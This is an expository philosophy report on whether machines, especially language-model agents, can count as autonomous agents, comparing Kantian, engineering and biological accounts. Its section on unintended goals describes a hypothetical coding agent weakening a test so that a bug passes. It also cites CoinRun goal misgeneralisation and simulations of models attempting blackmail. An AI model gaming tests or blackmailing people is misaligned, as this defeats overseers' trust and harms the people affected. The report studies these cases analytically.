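# Can machines be autonomous agents without self-determination?

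## What "autonomous" means for people, organisms and machines

"Autonomy" means self-rule, from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law", and Greek writers used it of cities that lived under their own laws. Engineers now apply it to cars, drones and software that work without someone directing each step. Philosophers mostly keep it for beings that decide for themselves what to aim at, and some theorists of biology use it for the way organisms maintain themselves. Whether a machine can be an "autonomous agent" depends largely on which meaning is intended. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of the word, but a substantial part remains once these meanings are separated.

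### Three senses of the word

An engineer who calls a car autonomous means that it can carry out a task without step-by-step human guidance, an ability this report calls *operational independence*. A passenger enters an address, and the car's software selects the route, lane and speed, and brakes for a cyclist without being told one is there. The philosopher Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts such machines with factory robots, which have long worked unattended, but only because people prepared their surroundings in advance. He also points out that the engineers' usage assumes a fixed purpose. Someone has already decided that the car is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, and "autonomous" describes only how well it does this unaided.

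Roboticists sometimes require an autonomous machine to do more than run without a driver. *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) describes a driverless subway train as merely automatic because it follows a predetermined sequence of actions. An autonomous robot, by contrast, learns and adapts to its setting, although someone else still sets its task.

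Philosophers usually have something stronger in mind: *self-determination*, or deciding for oneself which ends or principles to act on. The classic source is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785; 4:440–441 in the standard pagination). Kant defines autonomy there as "the property that the will has of being a law to itself", in the translation given by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares an autonomous person to a free state, whose citizens make its laws, by vote or through representatives, instead of having them imposed by a foreign power, as in a colony. Similarly, a person is autonomous when the principles that bind her get their authority from her own will.

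The opposite of autonomy is *heteronomy*, in which ends or rules from some other source govern a being. For Kant, someone who tells the truth to protect his reputation acts heteronomously, even though nobody is ordering him to. The rule binds him only because he wants a good reputation, and that desire is not a law he has given himself through reason. Much ordinary human conduct is heteronomous by this standard. Writers on machines mostly apply a looser one. Totschnig's example of autonomy is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to some project, such as attaining knowledge, with no reference to universal moral law. Because many people often fail Kant's stricter standard, a critic who calls machines heteronomous needs to say which standard they fail.

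In the biological sense, an autonomous system *maintains itself*. The usual example is a living cell, whose chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. Theorists call this organisational closure. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, traces the idea to Francisco Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), and adds that its connection with the ethical use of the word "autonomy" still needs working out. Negru (2016) describes biological autonomy more simply as the capacity of living systems to sustain themselves and survive when their environment disturbs them.

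Researchers in artificial life, who build systems with lifelike features, have used "autonomous" in both biological and engineering senses. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found that the field had not agreed on what defines autonomy. They proposed distinguishing *behavioural* autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from *constitutive* autonomy, which concerns its internal organisation. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when the battery runs low has some behavioural autonomy, but it does not make its own battery, brushes or casing.

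A system can be autonomous in one sense but not in another. A bacterium maintains itself but does not reflect on its ends, and a self-driving car does neither. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science whose account Wheeler adopts in part, nevertheless treated autonomy as a continuum, not a set of separate kinds. On her view a system is more autonomous the more its behaviour depends on its own past experience, the more its controlling mechanisms arise from within it instead of from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Wheeler notes that engineers can build all of these features to some degree, but he thinks they fall short of full autonomy, which requires an agent to arrive at a life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. He also asks what would make such a plan the agent's own, and Boden's criteria do not settle that.

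### Agents and their goals

An *agent* is something that acts, such as a dog chasing a leaf, rather than something that is only acted on, such as the leaf. What else agency requires is disputed. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports the standard philosophical definition, that an agent has the capacity to act intentionally. Many philosophers understand intention in terms of mental states that cause the action. The article also cites a more permissive list of criteria from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), which requires only that an artificial agent interact with its surroundings, operate autonomously and adapt.

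A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake and by which its other goals are judged. An *instrumental goal* is a step towards something further, as changing lanes is for a self-driving car making a trip. Machines already generate many instrumental goals. Pianca and Santucci describe robots that find and set themselves new tasks in pursuit of an aim as general as "be curious", which their designers gave them. In 2022 Pianca and Santucci wrote that human operators or users had always supplied the final goals, and that artificial agents worked only in specialised domains. The second claim is now out of date, since language models handle a very wide range of tasks. It is much harder to say whether the first is out of date too.

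A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of data, then adjust it with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they prefer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. To turn the model into an agent, they then surround it with software that supplies instructions, a task and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When the model's output calls a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or a preset limit stops it.

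*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" ("LLM" stands for large language model). In the guide, the work begins with a command from a human user or a discussion with one. That is the common case, but the programmer Simon Willison, who considered adding "set by a user" to his definition of an agent's goal, left it out because in some existing systems another model sets the goal. An agent's goals might therefore come from the rewards in training, the developer's instructions, a user's request or a second machine, and possibly from several of these at once.

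AI agents have no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and compare two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that the model direct its own processes and keep control over how it accomplishes a task. Neither implies that the system has chosen what to pursue, since "on your behalf" makes the purpose the user's and "how" refers to means. Yet *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that autonomy is a key property in all definitions of AI agents, even though the field has no standard way to measure it.

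### Three claims that cannot all be true

Put together, these usages produce a puzzle. Each of the following claims has some plausibility:

1. An autonomous agent must determine itself.
2. Machines do not determine themselves.
3. Some machines are autonomous agents.

These three claims can't all be true: autonomy requires self-determination, machines lack self-determination, and some machines are autonomous agents. If the first two are true, no machine is an autonomous agent.

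The contradiction is only apparent if "autonomous" means self-determination in claim 1 and operational independence in claim 3. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes "weak autonomy", which is choosing the means to goals that others supply, from "strong autonomy", which is setting one's own goals and values. This distinction does not settle whether a weakly autonomous machine is an agent at all or only a complicated instrument, which is the question that divides the positions.

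Some philosophers accept the first two claims and reject claim 3. They hold that machines are tools that only carry out purposes people give them, so the term "autonomous agent" misdescribes them. Others reject claim 3 for a biological reason. They argue that only a being that produces and maintains itself has anything at stake, and therefore only such a being has purposes. On this view, self-determination depends more on metabolism than on reflection, so an artificial organism might one day qualify as an autonomous agent, but a more intelligent computer would not.

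Those who think that agency does not need self-determination dispute Claim 1. On this view, a system can act towards a goal without having chosen it or being able to think about it, as many animals presumably do.

Totschnig disputes claim 2. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to change its final goal. He says this is possible in principle, not that engineers can build such an AI now. So he can accept the claim about present machines while denying that it must hold for every machine.

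On another view, whether a system is an agent depends on how an observer describes it. The observer has to choose where the system ends and what counts as pursuing a goal, and claim 3 may be true on one set of choices and false on another. A further view ties autonomy to authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when no principal, a party it works for, retains authority over its behaviour. Where its goals came from is irrelevant, so a machine whose builder gives up all authority over it is autonomous from its first step, and claim 1 fails. Claim 3 also becomes harder to satisfy than engineers suppose, because a self-driving car whose operator can recall it at any moment is not autonomous in this sense, however well it drives.

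### Two kinds of deflationism

*Deflationism* is the view that a term implies less than it seems to. A deflationist about "autonomous machine" denies that the phrase implies self-determination. People reach this conclusion in two ways.

Deflationists about machines take real autonomy to be self-determination and conclude that machines fall short of it. The philosophers Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) lean this way. They warn that when we describe robots "as if" they were autonomous or even responsible, we bring human values into an account of technical functions. Human autonomy is a normative notion that concerns how people ought to live and treat one another, while "technical autonomy" only describes what a device does. Inferring the first from the second means deriving an "ought" from an "is".

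Deflationists hold that the word "autonomous" has never required self-determination. On this view, a self-driving car is literally autonomous, just as a province can be autonomous without having a will. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* takes this view, as does much of the practical literature. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers make by choosing how involved the user is. It concedes that artificial agents may be incapable of true intention, and then uses "intention" broadly for any impetus to action.

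Deflationists about machines and deflationists about the word "autonomous" reach different conclusions if human beings lack self-determination too. That possibility is worth considering because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's attempt to prove the autonomy of the will apparently failed, and he later fell back on merely asserting that the moral law binds us. A deflationist about machines would have to conclude that people also fall short of autonomy, while a deflationist about the word could go on calling both people and cars autonomous. The second position is therefore safer, but if the word means so little, then nothing about blame, trust or moral standing follows from applying it.

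### Two charges of myth

Critics who call machine autonomy a myth also mean different things by this. Some mean that no machine works without people behind it. David Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves: Robotics and the Myths of Autonomy* (2015) makes this charge, as does an article by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues on the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems. Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Because nothing has either completely, they consider the term "autonomous systems" a misnomer, strictly speaking. Thomas Christian Bächle discusses the article in *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), a post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. He concludes that autonomy is a feature of relations between people and machines, not a property of either.

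This is a useful corrective to advertising. But it doesn't show that machines in particular lack autonomy, because it also applies to people, who are not fully self-sufficient either, as Bächle accepts. It is also compatible with machines being more or less independent.

The other charge is that no machine has ends of its own. In the conference talk *Limits of Autonomy*, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) calls the idea of robots that proactively determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She also reports pilot results in which people who could see how a robot's control system worked understood it better and judged it less autonomous. This suggests that we see some of the autonomy in machines because we don't know how they work. But the results concern observers' judgements and do not by themselves show that the robot had no ends.

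Either criticism can be true without the other. A fleet of taxis might recharge, repair and dispatch itself without any human employees. No hidden workers would be keeping it going, but its only goal might still be the one its makers gave it, to carry passengers. Conversely, a patient who depends on a ventilator and round-the-clock nursing can do almost nothing unaided, but she may still decide what the rest of her life is for.

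## The case that machines only carry out purposes given to them

Many philosophers would deny that the self-running taxi fleet is autonomous at all, and they say the same of every other machine. Their argument is short:

1. A system is autonomous only if it sets its own final goals.
2. A machine's final goals come from the people who design, train and use it.
3. So no machine is autonomous. Every machine is heteronomous, however well it performs.

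A machine that performs better is still carrying out a purpose given to it, because performance concerns how a purpose is achieved, not which purpose to pursue. For example, a car that finds a quicker route to Munich has not decided whether to go there.

The first premise takes autonomy to be self-determination. Engineers' definitions of autonomy support the second. In *Normgiving Technology*, Gransche (2024) quotes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology glossary for unmanned vehicles, in which an autonomous vehicle achieves its goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* also observes that most AI systems work towards externally defined goals.

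Gransche writes that a technical system is heteronomous in relation to its designers simply because it was constructed, which would settle the question for every possible machine. Elsewhere he limits his claim to systems that exist or are under development, and sets aside as speculative whether a machine might eventually have something like human reason or will. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but a new machine could make it false.

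### Choosing ends and choosing means

Gransche argues that people can be autonomous without inventing their own principles. A person may take a rule from tradition or from her parents, and she is autonomous because she can acknowledge it as binding or reject it. She can even accept a rule in general but suspend it for herself on one occasion. He thinks no robot could judge a rule valid for all robots, including itself, and then decline to follow it on a particular occasion. A fully autonomous car would have to be able to refuse a trip to Munich because it would rather rev its engine, which would make it useless.

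Gransche argues that an autonomous system only selects between courses of action, though engineers often say it "decides". A person in any situation could blink, sit down or hold her breath, but she rarely counts these as options, because she has already judged what matters. A machine, he argues, does not prefer one state of the world to another and so has no problems of its own. People give it both the options it compares and the criteria for comparing them.

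Gransche therefore calls "technical autonomy" a metaphor. People applied the label first to Greek city-states, then to persons, largely through Kant, and later to machines. Like an autonomous person, a robot works without remote control, but it doesn't give itself laws. Gransche doesn't want to ban the word, but he worries that people forget such differences. For example, a 2002 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory states that "an autonomous system has free will". He also fears that people will start to see themselves as rule-following machines, and that talk of self-governing technology hides the companies that write its rules.

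These are good reasons to use the word carefully, but its history does not support the second premise. Kant also transferred the word "autonomy" from politics to persons, yet Gransche treats personal autonomy as literal. He calls machine autonomy metaphorical because he thinks machines cannot reject their goals, so the metaphor is not evidence that they cannot.

Chatbots decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This is probably not the refusal Gransche has in mind, because developers train models to decline such requests, so the model is following its developers' rule instead of the user's instruction. A harder case would be a model that rejected its developers' rules because it judged them not worth following. Observers would then have to determine whether the rejection was a judgement or another effect of training, and Gransche offers no test for this.

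In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave a reason to think that no machine could pass such a test. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) reconstructs her argument. An agent must be able to form intentions, and to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do this." The "I" is essential. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer, so thinking about oneself under a description differs from thinking about oneself as "I". Baker held that no amount of third-person information compels the step to a first-person thought, and that computers only process such information by rules. On this view, computers cannot act on their own account. At most, a machine's agency derives from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

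Berkich answers that Baker's standard is too strict even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree without first thinking "I shall climb this tree", and would probably die if he had to think it first. Baker herself later accepted that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. She also came to hold that being made for a purpose is no deficiency in an object, which counts against Gransche's stronger claim that construction by itself makes a machine heteronomous. But climbing a tree to escape a tiger is a choice of means. Deciding what to live for may well require the reflective "I" that the caveman didn't need, so Berkich's reply supports machine action more than machine self-determination.

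### Heteronomous agents or mere tools?

The argument has two conclusions, that machines are not autonomous and that they are heteronomous. The philosopher Timothy Franz doubts that the second follows on Kant's own terms. Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives, which have the form "if I am to reach X, I must do Y", from the categorical imperative, which holds whatever one wants. A being that determines its ends only by hypothetical imperatives is heteronomous. AI systems seem to qualify because they run entirely on conditional instructions of this kind. Nagl (2022) draws roughly that conclusion in *Digital Technology*, where he describes algorithms as "imperatives of skill" with heteronomous characteristics.

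Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, points out a difficulty with calling machines heteronomous. Kant's interpreters have long debated whether following a hypothetical imperative is itself a free choice, and if it is, only a free being can be heteronomous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kantian heteronomy as letting inclinations and feelings determine what one does, and a route planner has no inclinations. Franz tentatively proposes that machines are heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as the tools of beings who do set ends.

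The second part of the conclusion holds on the looser standard that most writers on machines apply. But it is then rather trivial, because an alarm clock is also heteronomous in that sense. Critics who want to make a claim specific to AI still have to say whether a machine acts towards the ends it is given or is merely an instrument that people use.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, thinks that machines act, in a minimal sense. One of her examples is software that learns to monitor a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. It may have learned to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, but explaining why it overestimates the risk requires mentioning that its designers want people to seek help. Popa calls human goals "constitutive" of AI agency because a description of the software's operations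 alone would leave out what they are for, and so what counts as a malfunction. Any goals the software sets itself are sub-goals of the designed ones, so Popa concludes that only people can be morally responsible for the results.

Popa contrasts machines with animals, to which we can attribute the goals of survival and reproduction even if the animals cannot represent them. She would also contrast animals with artificial organisms that reproduced, because the makers' research project would explain why those organisms did so. However, someone else's purpose can explain why a creature has a goal without the goal belonging to that person. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, which explains why a collie circles sheep, but it would be odd to say that the urge to herd belongs to the breeder.

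The philosophers and cognitive scientists Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even minimal agency. Their paper, *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), replies to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had suggested that language models might build knowledge of the world out of their success at predicting text. The paper argues that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, since neither has purposes of its own. People use both for human purposes, and language models likewise perform only our tasks. The paper then says that even describing them as performing tasks concedes too much, because such models "do not really do anything at all".

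Part of their case concerns causation. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would change the sequence. The letter argues that people learn what it is to *make* something happen by acting, and that no amount of prediction can teach this. This is a reasonable objection to crediting a text predictor with causal understanding. It is weaker against a language model that runs in a loop with tools, because that system intervenes when it changes a line of code, runs the program and receives a different result. "Nothing at all" is therefore too strong a description of it. The comparison with the abacus still holds in another respect, since the changed line serves a repair that someone else wants.

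### The Autonomy Threshold

Hood (2025), in *The Autonomy Threshold*, gives the argument its sharpest form and presents the first premise as a theorem. The theorem concerns a system's "terminal evaluation function", the final standard by which whatever it does counts as success or failure. A system is autonomous if and only if:

- **G:** the system generates this standard from within; and
- **C:** the system is closed, meaning that no outsider keeps the authority to override what counts as success.

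A system is autonomous if and only if it meets both conditions, G and C. Hood argues that no deployed system does, because each relies on a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), a reward signal or human oversight for its final evaluation. Hood therefore classes language models, self-driving vehicles and teams of AI agents as "heteronomous instruments".

This conclusion follows if the biconditional is true and Hood has the facts right. A company that can retrain its model to a different standard has plainly kept authority over what counts as success. The biconditional is harder to establish. Any statement of what autonomy requires depends on a view of what autonomy is, and Hood takes his from philosophers, among them Kant, Harry Frankfurt and Joseph Raz. An engineer who uses "autonomy" to mean operational independence can reject that view and still accept every later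 step. The theorem therefore establishes that machines lack autonomy *in Hood's sense*, but not that an agent needs autonomy of that kind.

A machine can also meet one condition without the other. If a laboratory builds a machine with a fixed goal and then gives up all authority over it, the machine meets C but not G. Hood would deny that it is autonomous, while *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, which considers only who retains authority, would count it as autonomous. If a machine has somehow arrived at its own standard of success but its maker could still replace that standard, Hood again denies that it is autonomous, although one could just as well describe it as autonomous and under threat. C makes a being's autonomy depend on what others are entitled to do to it. By this criterion, a woman would lose her autonomy on the day her government acquired the authority to rewrite her values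 with a drug, even if no official ever used that authority.

Hood also argues that "levels of autonomy" are incoherent, because operational independence comes in degrees but evaluative independence is all or nothing. His targets include the US Department of Defense's taxonomies and SAE J3016, the car industry's six-level classification. But a scale of operational independence seems coherent, since Hood accepts that operational independence has degrees. At worst, "levels of autonomy" is a bad name for such a scale, and SAE in fact calls its levels "levels of driving automation". It is also not obvious that evaluative independence is all or nothing. An owner might have authority over some of a system's standards and not others, and under Hood's definition such a system has no evaluative independence.

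### A coding agent with ten sub-tasks

One example is a coding agent, a language model with access to a company's files and the means to run programs. A user tells it to fix a bug that charges customers sales tax twice. The agent writes itself a list of ten sub-tasks, which include reproducing the fault, finding the function that calculates the tax, looking for other code that calls this function, writing a test that fails while the bug is present, changing the function, and finally writing a summary for the user. Nobody specified any of the ten, which raises the question of whether they are the agent's own goals.

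Gransche's work with colleagues gives the most detailed answer, dividing autonomy into three levels. At the *normative* level someone sets or rejects a purpose, at the *strategic* level they choose how to achieve it, and at the *operational* level they choose the exact means. An autopilot that follows a fixed route is autonomous only operationally, while one that can select the route is also autonomous strategically. The agent's list of sub-tasks is strategic, and its individual edits are operational. People can delegate both levels to machines, but Gransche regards only the normative level as autonomy in the literal sense, and the agent contributed nothing at that level.

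| Account | Whose goal is the repair? | Whose are the ten sub-tasks? | What is the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gransche | The user's | The agent's, but only by metaphor | A heteronomous system |
| Franz | The user's | Conditional steps towards the user's end | A tool, heteronomous in a derivative sense |
| Popa | The user's and the designers' | The agent's, as sub-goals of human goals | A minimal agent |
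| Goddu and colleagues | The user's | The user's | A tool that does nothing itself |
| Hood | The user's, who can overrule what counts as success | The agent's, operationally | A heteronomous instrument |

All five deny that the repair is the agent's own final goal, but they disagree about the sub-tasks, as do people who work on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that covered the danger of AI pursuing its own goals. One participant considered an AI that writes a checklist for a human purpose, such as moving a database from one language to another, and then pursues an item on it. The participant insisted, "That's still an AI goal." Another held that harm comes from human values "imprinted into the model" rather than from any goals the AI has.

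The first participant is right about instrumental goals. The agent produced the list of ten sub-tasks, and that list is a better guide to what it will do next than the user's request. But the argument from given ends concerns final goals, so this is not a counterexample to it. If the user says that the tax function will be deleted tomorrow, all ten sub-tasks become pointless. Even if the agent discovered the planned deletion itself and stopped work, it would still be serving what it thought the user wanted.

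### Goals that nobody intended

Suppose instead that one of the ten sub-tasks is to weaken the new test, so that it passes even though customers still pay the tax twice. The user did not ask for this, and the developers did not want it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such behaviour can arise when developers adjust a model using feedback and reward the appearance of correctness instead of the completion of the task. Over a long series of steps, a small difference between the intended objective and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices.

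*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system pursues the intended objective in training and a different one afterwards. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the classic demonstration, which used a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers then placed coins at random, the trained agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they ignored the coin their designers had intended them to collect and ran to the end of the level.

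The second premise looks false here. No designer, trainer or user gave the CoinRun agents the goal of reaching the right-hand end. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, cites simulations in which leading models attempted blackmail that nobody had trained them to commit or asked for, and concludes more generally that AI agents "already promote goals of their own".

The best reply is that a goal can be unintended without the machine having chosen it, just as a typing error in a contract can bind a company to something neither party meant without the contract having chosen it. As Gransche says, a system can change its own criteria through machine learning, but only according to learning rules that come from outside. The CoinRun agents ran to the right because people had picked levels, a reward and a training procedure that together favoured doing so, not because the agents had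 considered both the coin and the right-hand end and settled on the second.

The reply works, but it changes what "given" means in the second premise. If a given goal is one that some person intended the machine to have, CoinRun is a counterexample to the premise. If it is any goal with causes outside the machine, the premise holds, but it no longer supports the claim that machines merely carry out *our* purposes (and human ends have outside causes too). This is most difficult for Goddu and her co-authors, because it is hard to say whose task an agent is performing when it runs past the coin. Hood has a similar difficulty. A trained network doesn't use its loss function once it is deployed, so the standard that guides its behaviour may differ from the one its developers imposed. He can still point to their authority to correct it, but then his argument rests on C rather than G.

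Popa can call the CoinRun agents' behaviour a malfunction. She discusses a toy robot that learns to race around a flat and injures a child, and she judges the robot by its designers' wider aims, which include safety. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agents failed at collecting coins. That is the right description for deciding whether to repair them, but predicting where they will go in the next level requires knowing the goal they learned, because a prediction based on the designers' purposes will be wrong.

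Gransche's account of human autonomy suggests a better second premise, that *machines do not consider their final goals and accept or reject them*. On this version, it doesn't matter whether a goal came from a designer's plan or an accident of training, just as it doesn't matter whether a person took her principles from her parents. CoinRun is not a counterexample to this premise. But adopting it means giving up the claim that machines only carry out purposes people gave them, along with the inference from "someone built it" to "it is heteronomous". Whether a particular machine can weigh its goals depends on how that machine works.

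## The case that only self-maintaining beings have purposes of their own

A bacterium swims towards sugar without considering whether sugar is worth having. Many theorists of biology nevertheless hold that it has a purpose of its own, and that a route planner, which cannot weigh its goals either, does not. They argue that only the bacterium has something at stake, because it disintegrates if it never finds food, while the route planner is unchanged if it fails to find a route. Present machines do not produce or maintain themselves, so on this view none of them is an autonomous agent.

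Some of these theorists say that a cell "determines itself", meaning that its activity helps bring about the conditions it needs to exist. They don't mean that the cell decides what to aim at, so "self-maintenance" is a less misleading name.

### How a cell maintains itself

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains step by step how organisational closure, the mutual production of a system's parts, works in a single free-living cell:

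1. Metabolism makes the parts. Chemical reactions turn nutrients into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
2. The inner milieu, a fluid whose composition the cell regulates tightly, lets these parts work. A new protein is only a chain until it folds into the right shape, and it folds properly only in suitable surroundings.
3. The membrane keeps up the milieu. Its transport proteins let nutrients and salts in and waste out.

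These processes depend on one another in a circle. Metabolism makes the fats and proteins that come together in the milieu to form the membrane. Metabolism requires enzymes, which are folded proteins. If the membrane fails, the milieu changes, proteins stop folding properly, and the cell can no longer make a new membrane.

Jaeger describes the circle in terms of *constraints*, structures that limit what a physical process can do, as a river's banks limit where the water can go. An enzyme is a constraint because it favours one chemical reaction over others. In a system with closure, every constraint depends on at least one other to produce it and helps to produce at least one other. Only this mutual dependence is "closed", though, and the cell dies if matter and energy stop flowing through it.

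Many lifeless processes are also circular. Water evaporates, falls as rain and evaporates again, and critics have asked whether the water cycle must then have a purpose too. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, reply that outside conditions are enough to produce the water cycle, whereas a cell helps to produce the conditions of its own existence, because without its constraints there would be no cell. They add that closure is necessary but not sufficient for biological autonomy. An autonomous system must also act on its surroundings and adjust its behaviour when conditions change.

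### A first goal that nobody assigned

Gambarotto and Mossio derive purpose from closure. On their account, a purposive thing exists partly because of its effects. A kettle exists because it boils water, but boiling water doesn't produce kettles. Manufacturers make them because people want hot water, so the kettle's purpose is *extrinsic*, meaning that the explanation of why it exists depends on someone else's goals. A cell has *intrinsic* purpose because its own activity produces it, without the need for an outsider, and its goal is its own continued existence. Jaeger likewise concludes that every organism, from bacteria to humans, has staying alive as its primary goal, and that "nobody told it to do so".

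Gambarotto and Mossio answer the objection that natural selection assigned the goal by arguing that selection can act only on organisms that already maintain themselves. They seem right that self-maintenance comes before selection in the order of explanation, but it is less clear that self-maintenance amounts to having a goal. Chemistry dictates that a cell will fall apart unless it takes in sugar. That doesn't make survival good from the cell's own point of view. Jaeger says that such goals require no thought or intention, so "purpose" here means only a standard by which the cell's behaviour succeeds or fails. Unlike any standard for a kettle, it doesn't come from a designer or an onlooker.

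Chanet and Eubelen (2019), however, use real-life cases in *Towards autonomous artificial agents?* to argue that autonomous activity can violate self-maintenance and even organisational closure. A mother octopus, for example, sacrifices herself for her eggs. Jaeger anticipates such cases and explains most of them by inclusive fitness, the spread of an organism's genes through its offspring and relatives, though he treats human suicide as a real exception. But if the octopus's behaviour makes sense only in terms of her lineage, the standard she meets does not come from her own closure. A defender could still hold that only self-maintaining beings have purposes, while admitting that not all of those purposes serve self-maintenance and that closure therefore does not show what they are.

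### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned this line of thought into a test. They began from what most definitions of an agent share, that it is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they drew three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

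- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, instead of relying on an observer to do so.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its interactions with the environment.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation.

The individuality condition already excludes ordinary robots. A robot counts as one thing because its parts hold together and because people find it useful to judge its performance as a whole. Barandiaran and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom an organism owns its identity while an artefact only borrows it. They also argue that if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another, leading to an infinite regress. This shows that some beings must mark themselves off as individuals, but not that all agents must, since a robot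 could borrow its identity from a human being and the regress would stop there.

Interactional asymmetry is harder to pin down. It can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Barandiaran and colleagues express the condition in three equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

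S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes at a rate that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q, so the relation is symmetrical. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, over some interval T, the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p, under which the two interact. For example, a diver standing on a cliff tenses her muscles and jumps, which puts her in free fall. Gravity then determines almost all of her motion, as it would if she had slipped, but by jumping she brought about the change in conditions herself.

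Normativity makes failure possible. A bacterium can fail to reach food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm comes from what Barandiaran and colleagues call *precariousness*. A living system runs down unless it keeps acting to prevent this, so there is always something it ought to do to continue. They apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
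|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cases show that the conditions are independent to some extent. The tremors come from the patient's own body but serve no norm of hers, while the warmth serves the kitten's needs without being the kitten's doing. (The kitten's result would change if an observer counted the whole cat family as one system, a point of Fred Cummins's that Tomczyk discusses in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024).)

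### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same test to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. The models fail on individuality because people build and maintain them, and the models do nothing to produce or repair themselves. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Once training is over, producing an answer also doesn't change the network, so any record has to go into the text it receives next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

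The models also fail on normativity, for two reasons. They are not precarious, since nothing happens to a model that answers badly, and the measure of error used to train them came from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted. This last observation is out of date. As they acknowledge, developers now build planning and self-checking into models that reason at length, and such models often correct an error partway through an answer without being asked. The argument from precariousness is unaffected, because nothing happens to these models either if they answer badly.

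Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models partly meet the criterion of interactional asymmetry. A bare language model mostly reacts to prompts, following a fixed, though probabilistic, path to the next piece of output. But each piece of output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly shapes what it will respond to. Memory, planning and tools strengthen this effect.

Some agents arguably satisfy the asymmetry condition in full. A coding agent that decides which file to open changes the conditions of its next exchange with its surroundings, much as the diver does. Barandiaran and Almendros also count the models' lack of self-defined norms against them on this condition, but the 2009 standard treats norms separately, since Parkinson's tremors satisfy asymmetry without serving any norm. If this is right, the case against language models rests on the other two conditions,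 and more computing power or better tools would not help them meet either.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are *automata*, which carry out complicated operations without human intervention but do not define their own identity or norms. The models' behaviour has the structure of purposeful action because they learned from texts that people wrote with purposes in mind, and because later training kept it within limits that people find acceptable.

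### Acting on someone's behalf

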